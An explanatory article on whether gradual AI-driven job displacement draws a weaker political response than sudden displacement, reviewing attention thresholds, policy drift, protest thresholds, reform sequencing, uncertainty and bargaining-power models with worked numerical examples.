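# Gradual and sudden job displacement by AI, and whether slow losses escape a political response

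## The claim and how it can be tested

Job displacement is the loss of people's work to machines. The term covers layoffs, jobs that employers leave unfilled, and pay that falls because a machine does the same work for less. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived a long argument about displacement because current systems draft text, write software and answer customers, tasks that fill office jobs in nearly every industry. Most of the argument is about how many jobs will disappear. A narrower dispute is about how fast they will disappear and how that speed affects politics.

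Gradual displacement is slow enough that most of it can happen through retirements, other departures and reduced hiring. Sudden displacement, which some writers call discontinuous, exceeds normal departures and so causes layoffs within months or a few years. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, for example, 8,000 might retire or leave each year. If employers need 5,000 fewer people each year, they can hire 3,000 replacements instead of 8,000 and dismiss nobody. If they need 30,000 fewer people in a single year, they must dismiss 22,000 even if they hire no one. In the gradual case, the people who lose are the 5,000 a year who would otherwise have been hired, most of whom will never know they lost out.

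Some writers conclude that gradual job loss is more dangerous than sudden job loss. If AI takes jobs over decades, one occupation after another, no single year looks like an emergency. The people who lose their jobs do not share an employer or a dismissal date, so they do not organise, and governments do little. By the time the total is impossible to overlook, employers and the state need workers less, and workers have little bargaining power left. A sudden loss of the same number of jobs would hurt more at the time, but it would force a response while workers could still influence it.

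Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same contrast, because slow losses give people time to adjust. Older workers retire, younger ones train for something else, new firms appear, and legislators can correct measures that fail. Sudden loss puts many people out of work at once, when few employers are hiring, and leads governments to pass hurried laws or none at all.

### Who argues that slow loss is worse

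The claim has its academic origin in writing about catastrophic risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes by which AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a system more intelligent than people. The accumulative route is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this route to the frog in slowly heating water, and she counts economic destabilisation among the disruptions. In her view, the decisive route calls for central control of advanced AI, while the accumulative route calls for a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find.

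Her paper describes the general pattern, small harms that nobody adds up, but it is weak support for the claim about jobs. The damage in her scenario for 2040 comes from speed, because automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 too quickly for workers to move into other work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where they argue that economic growth could mask a shift of power away from people.

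*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) applies nearly the whole argument to employment. It argues that political systems respond slowly to structural change in the labour market, especially when companies present the change as successful innovation. By the time displacement shows up in tax receipts, demand for social services or political anger, institutions may already be badly damaged.

Newspaper and newsletter commentators make the claim more plainly. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, predicts a "slow, steady erosion" in the Washington Examiner commentary *AI won’t cause a sudden job apocalypse, but a war of attrition* (2026). He expects companies to freeze hiring and let posts lapse, and the pattern to become obvious only when workers have nowhere left to go. Catalfamo, in *The Silent Displacement of a Generation*, describes three junior analysts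 becoming one without any announcement, and complains that politicians ignore such losses. The Center for Humane Technology, in *What is Really Going On With AI and Jobs?*, warns that focusing the debate on the unemployment rate lets harm build up quietly until it is much harder to reverse.

Steinhauser's main precedent is American farming, which fell from about 41 percent of the workforce in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000. The decline was slow, at roughly 3 percent of the remaining share each year. Yet he also writes that the United States kept prospering because it prepared for such transitions and dealt with them. If so, the decline of farming was a slow change that did get a response.

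### Who argues that slow change is safer

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The patient expect AI to displace and assist workers over several decades, because the systems still fail at long and complex tasks, make errors that someone has to check, and are of little use until firms reorganise. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. The patient mostly favour collecting better data, fixing particular parts of the safety net, and holding off on drastic measures until there is evidence that they are necessary. Bertolami (2026), in *What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse?*, uses speed to distinguish a decline that an economy can absorb from a collapse. He measures speed by how long an occupation takes to lose half of its peak employment.

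Another defence of slow change is that it leaves time to prepare better policy. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, expects a populist wave to bring blunt bans on AI and punitive taxes unless someone has drafted better ideas beforehand. But the essay also partly supports the other side, because it describes American politics as reactive. It guesses that a real backlash will require a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment and a clear public story that AI is to blame, though it admits that the figure is arbitrary. Because this threshold depends on how far unemployment rises, not how fast, slow losses could also reach it, unless the people whom nobody hires stop looking for work and drop out of the unemployment count.

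Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios more directly. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. Real people, he argues, interpret what is happening to them, form movements and strike, and this resistance can slow a technology down or redirect it. He cites the Hollywood writers who bargained over AI in 2023. His historical parallels, which he offers as heuristics, show that workers mobilise against machines, but not whether they mobilise as much when the machines arrive slowly, which is the point in dispute.

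### Four links

The claim is a chain, and each link could fail while the others hold.

1. Attention: people notice a slow job loss less than a sudden loss of the same size.
2. Organisation: when people notice a loss less, they take less collective action over it.
3. Policy: less collective action means weaker policy, or later policy.
4. Leverage: by the time policy comes, workers have less power to shape it.

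The attention link would fail if voters, journalists or legislators noticed slow losses as readily as sudden ones. Mint's *Yes, AI will impact jobs. No, you don't need to panic* recalls a 1961 Time magazine article in which Elmer Holland, a former congressman from Pennsylvania, named "the worker who is not hired" as one of automation's greatest problems. This is almost exactly gradual displacement, so his remark suggests that politicians can notice slow losses, but it doesn't show that voters do.

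The test for organisation is whether people mount a coordinated political response, meaning collective action across occupations that changes law, public spending or ownership. Scattered protests and individual votes do not count. The link would fail if people organised against slow losses about as often as against sudden ones. It would also be weaker if attention to losses did little to make people organise. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* observes that AI is transforming work "in plain view" and that this has still prompted little forethought about the social effects, which suggests that noticing a change is not enough to produce a response. Discontent also does not always lead to the politics that researchers expect. Political economists have tended to assume that displaced workers will demand more public spending and support redistributive parties. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why,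 then, welfare payments have not stopped such workers from drifting towards populists.

The proposed link between mass pressure and policy would be weaker if governments acted strongly without such pressure, or if sudden shocks produced plenty of pressure but no law. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, starts from a common view that political conflict begins only after machines have displaced workers, and examines what parties do beforehand. Early legislation would count against the link even if the public had noticed nothing.

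Policy can also come late when people are watching closely but draw the wrong lesson from what they see. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI to resemble earlier automation at first, with new jobs and stable employment, and later to displace people on a much larger scale. During the early phase, the people who warned of fundamental change will seem to have been wrong, and they will lose credibility just when their measures become most necessary.

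The last link concerns economic leverage, the power workers have because employers and governments need their labour, spending and taxes. A strike, for example, works because the employer loses something. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles distinguishes this power from income, because a universal basic income could replace a lost wage without giving its recipients more say over the economy. The leverage link would fail if workers kept their influence by other means, above all by voting, after employers needed them less. It would need revision if something other than displacement had weakened workers' power. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in Washington blames the weaker bargaining position of American workers on the decline of unions, the erosion of the federal minimum wage and changed priorities in macroeconomic policy, and explicitly does not blame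 technology.

The claim is demanding because all four of its links must hold. If each link had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 41 percent. Writers on both sides also tend to overlook that a weaker response to slow losses is a failure only if the need was as great as with sudden ones. If slow displacement does less harm to each person affected, a smaller programme might be the right one, so a fair test has to compare the response with the harm.

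### What pace is not

The pace of job losses is easily confused with their size. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares two forecasts. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, while Goldman Sachs estimates an effect of about half a percentage point. These forecasts differ in size as well as speed, so a government that responded to the losses Amodei predicts but ignored those Goldman Sachs predicts might be reacting only to their size.

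Exposure figures add to the confusion because they measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, not jobs lost. The Oman Observer, in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, cites some estimates that as many as 70 percent of jobs have some exposure. Tawil treats such estimates as an upper bound. Brookings, in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, compared exposure with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found little correlation.

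Geographic concentration is also separate from speed. In the China shock, the loss of US manufacturing jobs after imports from China surged in the 2000s, particular towns bore much of the damage. Neighbours in these towns share a grievance and a representative in the legislature. But concentrated losses can be slow, as when a mining valley empties over forty years, and dispersed losses can be sudden, as when a bank dismisses thousands of people across a country in one afternoon.

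Another factor is attribution, meaning whether people blame a job loss on technology, trade, immigration, an employer or the government. In a 2011 interview, Barack Obama linked the weak American recovery to cash machines and airport kiosks. The newsletter Slow Boring recalls the interview and says its writer thought at the time that the automation theory was wrong. Jedlička argues that the true cause of a layoff matters less politically than the cause the public believes in. Slow losses may well be harder to attribute to any cause, and if so, that difficulty is part of why they would escape a political response. To test this, a study has to vary blame and speed separately.

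People also confuse the pace of job loss with its nearness, or how soon it begins. A sudden loss may be twenty years away while a slow one is already under way, and people who are unconcerned about the sudden loss are then reacting to its distance rather than its pace.

Even with these distinctions, the same job losses can be gradual nationally and sudden locally. Semafor's *Why AI job losses will take longer than you think* recounts that telephone switchboard jobs took at least six decades to disappear after the invention of automatic switching. But a single exchange that converted to dialling could lose most of its operators at once. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to specify whether they mean the speed that workers experienced or the speed that a national government saw.

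Pace can also change partway. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which people and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, sort into competing firms. Let a(h) be the best output per worker that a firm can reach when a share h of its workforce is human. If the curve is concave, a blend of people and AI does better than a simple average of the two kinds alone. Firms then mix them, and they replace people little by little as AI improves. If the curve is convex, blending costs output, and firms become all-human or all-AI. Write r for the cost of running one AI agent and w for the lowest wage people will accept. Where all-AI firms are already operating, human firms keep everyone employed as long as

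a(0)/r < a(1)/w

and employ nobody once the inequality reverses. With r equal to w, AI firms that produce 99 units per worker against 100 in human firms leave every person in work, and at 101 they leave none. As AI agents get better at coordinating with one another, the curve can bend from concave to convex, so that an industry sheds workers slowly for a while and then all at once. The three researchers stress that these are results of their assumptions and not forecasts, and the model contains no voters or government. It does show why "gradual or sudden" may be a false choice. On a path that starts slowly and then breaks, the pessimists would expect the break to find workers already weakened, while the optimists would expect the slow years to have given everyone time to prepare.

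### What the evidence can show

Formal models and theories of politics can show that the claim is coherent and which assumptions it needs, but not how often those assumptions hold.

Experiments are the cleanest way to isolate the effect of pace. A researcher can randomly assign people to read about the same number of job losses, blamed on the same cause but spread over either one year or twenty, and compare their reactions. Such an experiment measures responses to a few minutes of reading. It provides evidence about attention and perhaps willingness to act, but hardly any about what a parliament does after fifteen years of slow decline.

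Historical cases cover the whole process, from the first lost jobs to the eventual law and the people who shaped it. But there are few of them, and they always differ in more than the pace of job loss, including in wars, recessions and changes in the right to vote. If slow losses do escape notice, the historical record is also biased, because those losses leave fewer petitions, hearings and newspaper reports, and historians will know most about the slow losses that people noticed.

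Statistical studies of elections can compare hundreds of regions within one country, some with many robots or competing imports and some with few. These comparisons are much better suited to studying voting than national policy, because every region has the same national laws. Most also detect how much displacement a region suffered more readily than how quickly it happened.

The events of 2025 and 2026 are the only direct evidence about AI, and they can show whether people and parliaments react early. But a flat unemployment rate is consistent with both gradual displacement and no displacement, so Tawil recommends also watching junior hiring in exposed professions, business spending on AI, and wages. Leicht adds that Anthropic's published usage data omitted business customers and programs that call the model automatically, where replacement of workers is most likely to appear. Recent events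 provide almost no evidence on the leverage link, because no country has yet gone through a displacement large enough to make its workers' labour, spending and taxes dispensable.

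## Theories of attention and collective action under slow change

Political scientists, sociologists and economists worked out most of the reasoning behind the claim long before anyone applied it to AI. They offer four mechanisms that could make slow job losses draw a weaker response than sudden ones. People may notice only large changes, laws may lose their force when nobody updates them, people with a grievance may wait for others to protest first, and a government or an employer may confront groups of workers one at a time. Each mechanism depends on assumptions about memory, foresight or organisation.

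### Attention thresholds

Suppose that voters react only when more than 1 percent of a country's original jobs disappear within a year. They would react if 12 percent disappeared in one year, but not if the same loss were spread evenly over 15 years, because only 0.8 percent would disappear each year.

The result changes if voters compare the present with a fixed starting point and react once the total loss exceeds 3 percent. Losses on the slow path reach 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and then 3.2 percent, so voters react in year 4, with almost three-quarters of the losses still to come. The claim that slow losses escape notice therefore depends on a shifting baseline, the habit of judging the present against the recent past. Researchers can test whether people have this habit through experiments on noticing gradual change, and can calculate how strong it would have to be for the claim to hold.

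Most people probably fall somewhere between total forgetting and perfect memory. Suppose voters carry a share k of each year's unanswered concern into the next year. With k at one half and a threshold of 1, concern stands at 0.8 in the first year and at 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 in the second, which is enough for a reaction. Over many years concern rises towards

0.8 / (1 − k)

and this stays at or below 1 only if k is 0.2 or less. Voters would have to forget at least four-fifths of their concern every year for the slow path to escape them. If the threshold is 3, they need to forget only about 27 percent a year. The claim is therefore much easier to believe where it takes a great deal to stir people, and harder to believe where they react to modest losses.

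Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that policymakers have more information than they can attend to, because interest groups, research institutes and agencies compete to supply it. An ideal government would combine many indicators into a weighted index and adjust its policies in proportion. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many separate influences of similar weight tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve, so such a government's year-to-year policy changes should follow one too.

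Jones and Baumgartner collected annual percentage changes in the categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. They found far more tiny changes, and far more very large ones, than a bell curve would produce. They attribute this to policymakers fixing on one indicator and neglecting the others until they no longer can, then overcorrecting. To illustrate this, they simulated five indicators. With equal weights, the sum had a kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, of 2.94, close to the 3.0 of a normal distribution. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

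Politicians and newspapers follow the unemployment rate more closely than any other indicator, but it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. During gradual displacement, a government that relies on it alone could misjudge the labour market for years, and its error would keep growing.

Political institutions add friction of their own, since legislators have to bargain and opponents can obstruct. With the political scientist James Stimson, Jones and Baumgartner simulated a government that receives a signal S in each period and has a friction threshold C. Its response R follows a simple rule:

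R = bS if S plus the unanswered part of earlier signals exceeds C; otherwise R = λbS

Here b sets the size of a full response, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of a weak signal gets through. If λ is 0, the government does nothing until pressure passes the threshold. The unanswered part of each signal carries over to the next period, though a later signal in the opposite direction can cancel it, as when a problem goes away without government action. Over a million simulated periods, any appreciable friction produced long stretches of near-stability and occasional large jumps. Changes in real budgets were more extreme than those in the simulation. The two political scientists attribute the difference mainly to cascades, in which attention to an issue draws more attention to it, and to the limits of human attention, both of which they had left out of the model. Walgrave and Vliegenthart,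 in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, found evidence that friction and cascades each contributed to bursts of attention in the Belgian parliament of the 1990s.

Writers who think slow losses escape a response can draw on the low-signal half of this model. *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) restates that half: governments give too much attention to a few issues and too little to the many that never become urgent enough. But unanswered signals carry over, which works against the claim. The simulation's signals are random, so good news regularly relieves the pressure from bad, whereas a steady decline brings bad news every year and the pressure builds. With C at 3, λ at 0 and an annual signal of 0.8, the accumulated signal crosses the threshold in year 4, as it does with a fixed baseline. If small measures answer half of each year's signal, the crossing comes in year 7. The model therefore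 predicts a late and probably excessive response more readily than no response.

The budget figures support the general pattern of neglect and overcorrection, but they are not broken down by how quickly problems develop, so they cannot show that slow problems get less attention than fast ones of the same size. Legislators also have a reason to look for trouble before it reaches the threshold, because a member who waits until voters are angry may lose the seat. Jones and Baumgartner cite the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who described how members of Congress try to estimate what their constituents would care about if a challenger raised it in the next campaign.

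### Creeping crises

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places, gives advance signs, receives varying degrees of attention, and meets an inadequate response from the authorities. They distinguish the growth of the threat from the growth of attention to it, because the two can move at different speeds.

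AIDS is one of their examples. Americans died of the disease for years while politicians avoided mentioning it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985. Another example is organised crime in the Netherlands. Experts had warned about drug gangs for years, but politicians called for a comprehensive effort only in September 2019, when a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer who represented a key witness against a gang leader.

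In both cases a slow process produced a sudden event, which drew the attention that the process had not. Political scientists call this a focusing event, and it need not provide new information. Jones and Baumgartner cite the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where American policymakers disregarded plenty of signs of abuse until photographs appeared. A gradual decline in office jobs could also produce a focusing event, such as a famous company closing its entire customer service department. The closure would hardly change the total number of jobs lost, but reporters would have a date, a place and people to interview. Slow displacement escapes notice for long only if such events are rare or if nobody connects them with the trend.

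Boin and colleagues describe another way attention can fail, in which authorities successfully treat a symptom, people stop worrying, and the underlying threat keeps growing. A retraining grant for one group of laid-off illustrators could have this effect if it convinced the public that the problem was solved. Repeated small responses would then be worse than none, because each would reduce the concern that might have led to a larger programme. The Jones and Baumgartner model gives less reason for pessimism, because small measures delay the large response but the problems they leave unaddressed still accumulate.

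A slow crisis also gives authorities time to act. This is the optimists' main point, and Boin and colleagues accept it, but they argue that time helps only those who know they need to use it. They add that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it because many people depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or cars that emit carbon. The same could happen with AI if most voters enjoyed its products while a minority lost work to it. Better information would not produce a response in that case, because the public would already have it.

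The concept of a creeping crisis is useful for describing such cases but is weak evidence that slowness causes neglect. An inadequate response is part of the definition, so a slow threat that authorities handled well does not count. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard's later collection of case studies, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, includes antimicrobial resistance and migration caused by climate change, neither of which has been comprehensively solved. To find out whether slow threats are usually neglected, researchers would also need to study those that societies dealt with in time. Attention to sudden crises can also fade quickly. Boin and colleagues cite the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that the public soon grows bored with any problem. A mass layoff may dominate the news for a month but be forgotten before a legislature has drafted a bill.

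### Policy drift

Policy drift occurs when a law stays the same while changing conditions make it protect fewer people. The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea to explain how social protection in the United States could shrink without any vote to cut it. Paul Pierson, another political scientist, has argued that his discipline concentrates on causes and effects that unfold quickly and so overlooks slow ones.

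Inflation can reduce the value of a benefit without any legislator voting for a cut. If a law caps unemployment benefits at $400 a week and prices rise by 3 percent a year, after ten years the maximum benefit buys what $298 bought at the start. Inflation erodes the federal minimum wage in the same way, and EPI counts that erosion among the causes of workers' weaker bargaining position.

Gradual displacement can cause drift even without inflation. In the earlier example of an occupation that shrinks by 30,000 jobs in one year, the 22,000 people whom employers dismiss can all claim unemployment benefit under a law that covers people who lose a job they held. If employers cut the same 30,000 jobs over six years by hiring less, nobody can claim under that law, including the people who would have filled those posts. Many of them find other work, though, and so need less help than someone dismissed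 at 50. The gap in benefits is therefore partly drift and partly a reflection of a real difference in harm.

Drift is hard to repair because updating a law is harder than leaving it alone. In the United States a bill normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, so a single refusal is enough to keep the old law. If each had an independent 60 percent chance of agreeing, the bill would pass about 22 percent of the time. Groups that profit from the old law also tend to be better organised. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, summarise the standard account, in which a few people with large gains at stake will pay for lobbying, while many people who each lose a little leave the effort to others.

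The speed of job loss affects policy drift by changing how strongly people demand a response. Jones and Baumgartner note that opponents hinder a proposal only when they choose to fight it. When demand is weak, obstruction takes little effort and is usually enough to block change. When demand is very strong, some would-be opponents join the winning side instead, and the resulting law may go further than the problem warrants. A mass layoff is more likely to create such strong demand than a decade of reduced hiring.

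However, drift also occurs when change is sudden. A law written for factory workers suits a translator who loses work in a mass layoff no better than one who loses clients over ten years. Drift therefore explains why slow losses in particular escape a response only if sudden losses reliably create enough pressure to overcome obstruction, which is an empirical question. Legislators can also prevent some drift in advance by linking a benefit to prices or by including triggers that automatically extend unemployment payments when joblessness rises. Under such rules, the benefit does not erode when legislators fail to act, and those who want to cut it need a majority.

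### Thresholds for joining a protest

People who notice a loss may still not act on it. Protest is risky for the first few people and safer for those who come later, so many people join only when enough others already have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The economist Timur Kuran later used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them. He argued that people hide their discontent, so nobody knows how many others are ready to join.

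Consider ten workers who would never protest while employed. Once dismissed, the first will protest alone, the second if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. If all ten lose their jobs in the same month, the first starts, the second joins, then the third, until all ten are protesting.

Now suppose the workers lose their jobs one a year in the same order, and each stays angry for only a year before finding other work, moving away or giving up. In year 1 the first worker protests alone. By year 2 that worker has stopped protesting, so the second, who needs one companion, does not protest. The third needs two companions and has none. The same ten dismissals produce one protester in ten years.

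The outcome in this example depends on how long anger lasts and on who loses their job first. If anger never faded, the protest would grow by one person a year and reach all ten in year 10. If the boldest worker instead loses their job last, and everyone stays angry, no one protests for nine years. In year 10 the boldest worker starts to protest and the other nine join at once. Anyone who had judged the workers' discontent by the number of protests would have missed it until then. Slow losses can therefore produce a sudden movement if people stay angry and lack only someone to start it.

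Simultaneous job losses do not guarantee a movement. Granovetter showed that a single person can determine whether a protest spreads. Suppose ten workers lose their jobs together. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on. If the second worker needs two companions instead of one, the first protests alone and nobody joins. Two towns with almost identical grievances could therefore react very differently to the same mass layoff, so it is risky to draw general lessons from one or two famous cases.

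Organisations can preserve some of what individuals forget. A trade union keeps its members, funds and list of grievances from one year to the next, and it can call workers out on strike before they have lost anything themselves. If a union in the example called out all ten workers together in year 1, none of them would have to wait. Gradual displacement is therefore more dangerous where unions are weak or absent, as in most private offices. This also suggests that the pace of job loss may matter less than whether the workers had an organisation before it began.

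Uncounted losses create a separate problem that unions cannot easily solve. Dismissed workers know they have lost a job, but an applicant who receives no reply may blame the competition, a poor CV or bad luck, and has no former colleagues to protest with. Threshold models, in which people act once they see enough others acting, are of little use here because these applicants do not know they belong to the affected group.

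### Dividing workers by sequence

In threshold models of protest, nobody plans the order of the losses. In the early 1990s, economists studied governments that did plan it. Industries in the formerly communist countries of eastern Europe employed far too many workers, and reformers needed political consent to dismiss some of them. Roland (2002) writes in *The Political Economy of Transition* that such political constraints were of overriding importance and led to a body of theory on how to get reforms through.

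Dewatripont and Roland (1992), in *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints*, model a government that wants to cut staff in a sector, make those who remain work harder, and pay as little compensation as possible. The workers differ from one another, and the government proposes plans that need either majority or unanimous approval from them. With majority voting over two periods, it can win approval for a plan that leaves a majority worse off over time.

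Suppose there are three equal groups of workers, A, B and C. When one group is dismissed, each of its members loses 10, and everyone in the other two groups gains 3 from lower taxes and cheaper goods. The government proposes dismissing the groups one at a time.

| Proposal | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss A | −10 | +3 | +3 | Passes, B and C in favour |
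| Dismiss B | +3 | −10 | +3 | Passes, A and C in favour |
| Dismiss C | +3 | +3 | −10 | Passes, A and B in favour |
| All three at once | −4 | −4 | −4 | Fails unanimously |

Each dismissal passes by two votes to one, but after the third everyone is worse off than at the start. If the government had proposed all three together, all the workers would have refused. Of the four mechanisms, this is the clearest case of gradual change defeating opposition that sudden change would unite.

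Foresight alone does not save the workers. Suppose the votes are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. C knows that A and B will outvote it in the third round whatever it does in the second, so it may as well take the 3 in the second round. B reasons the same way in the first round. All three can see how the sequence ends, but each still votes for every step except the one that hurts it.

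A group that expects to be dismissed later will oppose an earlier group's dismissal if blocking it makes its own dismissal unlikely enough. Suppose group B gains 3 from group A's dismissal and would lose 10 from its own. Dismissing A also raises the probability of B's dismissal by p, because it sets a precedent or weakens a shared union. B's expected loss is then 10p, so if p exceeds 0.3, B sides with A and together they defeat the proposal. Many British coal miners acted on this reasoning when they went on strike in 1984, although their own pits were not yet on a closure list.

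B has less reason to refuse when its own dismissal is further away. Suppose B discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, dividing a loss by 1.1 for each year until it arrives. A dismissal next year then weighs 9.1, and B refuses if p exceeds 0.33. A dismissal ten years away weighs only 3.9, and B refuses only if p exceeds 0.78. Some members of B will also have retired by then. In a slower sequence, it can therefore be rational for people to abandon the groups dismissed before them, even if they foresee everything correctly.

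In Dewatripont and Roland's model, the government can also threaten a worse proposal later. Suppose B expects A and C to outvote it next year, leaving it with a loss of 10. The government offers B a loss of 6 today in return for its vote on a plan that also takes 6 from A and benefits C. B accepts because it foresees the larger loss. The plan passes with the votes of B and C, although A and B, two-thirds of the workers, end up worse off than if nothing had changed.

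The two economists found this encouraging because they were studying reforms that would make the economy more efficient. They concluded that people should not overestimate democracy as an obstacle to such reforms. In *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, Wei (1997) finds that a majority may block a beneficial reform introduced all at once but accept it in stages, because the stages divide the opposition. Where voters would accept either version, he finds that introducing the whole reform at once often has more support and is more efficient. Whether a divided opposition is a danger or an advantage depends on whether the change is worth having, which these models cannot determine for AI.

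*On the Political Economy of Labor Market Flexibility* describes a division that resembles gradual displacement more closely. In its model, people with jobs vote down a complete loosening of employment protection but agree to a two-tier system, in which existing staff typically keep their protection and new staff have less. Support for further loosening then grows, but voters can anticipate this, which limits how much they will accept at first. Hiring freezes divide workers along the same line, because existing staff keep their jobs and the losses fall on applicants, who have no vote in the firm or its union.

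The sequencing models apply only partly to AI. No government presents AI layoffs to the workforce for approval, and thousands of employers decide their order. The closest political equivalent is a series of requests for help. For example, translators ask for support while accountants feel safe, and by the time accountants ask, the translators have moved on to other work. The sequence also breaks if early losers become allies of those who come next. In the example, A votes to dismiss B because it gains 3. If B's members would then compete with A's for scarce jobs, and A would lose more than 3 as a result, A votes with B and the sequence stops after the first dismissal.

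### Not knowing who is next

In the three-group case, each group knows its place in the queue, but few office workers know when AI might displace them. Fernandez and Rodrik showed that this kind of uncertainty can turn a majority against a change, even one that would benefit most people.

In their example, 40 of 100 people work in a sector that will expand and 60 in one that will shrink. A reform gives each of the 40 a gain of 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 will move successfully and also gain 0.2, and 40 will lose 0.2. If everyone knew their fate, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 do not know which of them will be the lucky 20, so each works out the average:

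(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.067

All 60 vote against, and the reform fails. The voters in this example are rational and indifferent to risk. People who dislike risk would resist even more.

If the same reasoning applies to AI, widespread uncertainty about who will be displaced next could produce opposition long before most of the losses occur, even if they begin slowly. The pessimists' argument would then fail at the organisation step, because people who had lost nothing would already have a reason to act with those who had lost their jobs.

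Fernandez and Rodrik acknowledge that uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that hurts most of them. In their second example, only 10 of 100 people begin in the expanding sector. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, so each has an expected gain of about 0.015. Everyone votes for the reform, and 70 people regret it. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that voters can later repeal such a reform but never see the results of one they reject, so over time uncertainty favours the status quo. They point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where business opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and then became its firmest supporter.

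Ciccone's 2004 comment *Resistance to Reform*, which shares its title with the original article, disputes this bias. Once a change is in place, some workers pay to switch into the sector that benefits from it. They then have a reason to defend the change, even if they would have opposed it had they known the full cost beforehand. Workers can also choose not to switch, which limits how much they can lose and makes an uncertain change more attractive. In his analysis of the original article's model, uncertainty can therefore lead to a permanent reform that informed voters would have rejected. Something similar could happen with AI if many workers spend years learning to use it and then oppose limits on it. Slow adoption would give more of them time to learn.

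A more basic difficulty in applying the theory to AI is deciding what counts as the status quo. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, nothing changes unless a majority approves. Employers can adopt AI without a vote, but a tax, a restriction or a new benefit needs a majority. People who cannot tell whether they would gain from such a policy may reject it for the same reasons the 60 workers rejected free trade. Uncertainty then reinforces drift, because the law stays the same while displacement continues.

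Insurance is the proposal most likely to overcome this, because it is worth most to people who do not know whether they will need it. Suppose 30 of 100 workers will each lose $40,000 in income. Full insurance costs $12,000 per worker, which equals each worker's expected loss while nobody knows who the 30 are, so anyone who dislikes risk will vote for it. Once the names are known, the other 70 will vote against it because they would pay $12,000 for nothing.

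The order in which people learn whether their jobs are safe may matter more for insurance than the speed of the losses. If AI threatens many occupations at once and nobody can predict which will go first, even a slow decline leaves a long period in which a majority wants insurance. If occupations decline in a predictable order, that majority shrinks each time another group discovers that it is safe. Fernandez and Rodrik mention the economist Anne Krueger's suggestion that people feel more sympathy for losers they can identify than for an equal number they know only as a statistic. Dismissed workers may therefore gain sympathy as support for insurance shrinks, but people who would otherwise have been hired mostly remain a statistic, even after the uncertainty is gone.

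## Bargaining power and the cost of a late response

A late response to job losses can still be generous. Suppose a government ignores displacement for fifteen years and then starts paying every displaced worker a decent income. The neglect did harm while it lasted, but if the payments continue, the workers are secure from then on. The leverage step in the pessimists' argument implies that the payments may not continue, because a government and employers who no longer need these people can stop paying them without losing much.

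### Why a temporary threat can win lasting rights

The reasoning comes from nineteenth-century Europe, where rich minorities controlled the governments of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They extended the vote even though they knew that poorer voters would tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that they did so to prevent revolution, and that a promise of money would not have been enough.

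In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. Each year, the poor are able to revolt with probability q. In such a dangerous year, the elite can pay them a transfer and keep power, or give them the vote and let them set taxes themselves. The elite would rather pay the transfer because it can stop paying when the danger passes. The poor know this, so they count only the payments they expect to receive in dangerous years.

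Let T be the yearly transfer, and suppose people value each year's money at a fraction β of the previous year's. A transfer that never stops is worth T/(1 − β). If the elite pays only in dangerous years, and this year is one of them, the transfer is worth

T × [1 − β(1 − q)] / (1 − β)

With β at 0.9, the permanent transfer is worth ten years' payments. The intermittent one is worth 8.2 years' payments if q is 0.8, but only 1.9 if q is 0.1. Suppose the poor will revolt unless they get the equivalent of five years' payments. The elite can buy them off with transfers when danger is frequent, but when it is rare, the poor will not trust the promise and only the vote will satisfy them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper, but it does not affect these figures, which follow from ordinary discounting.

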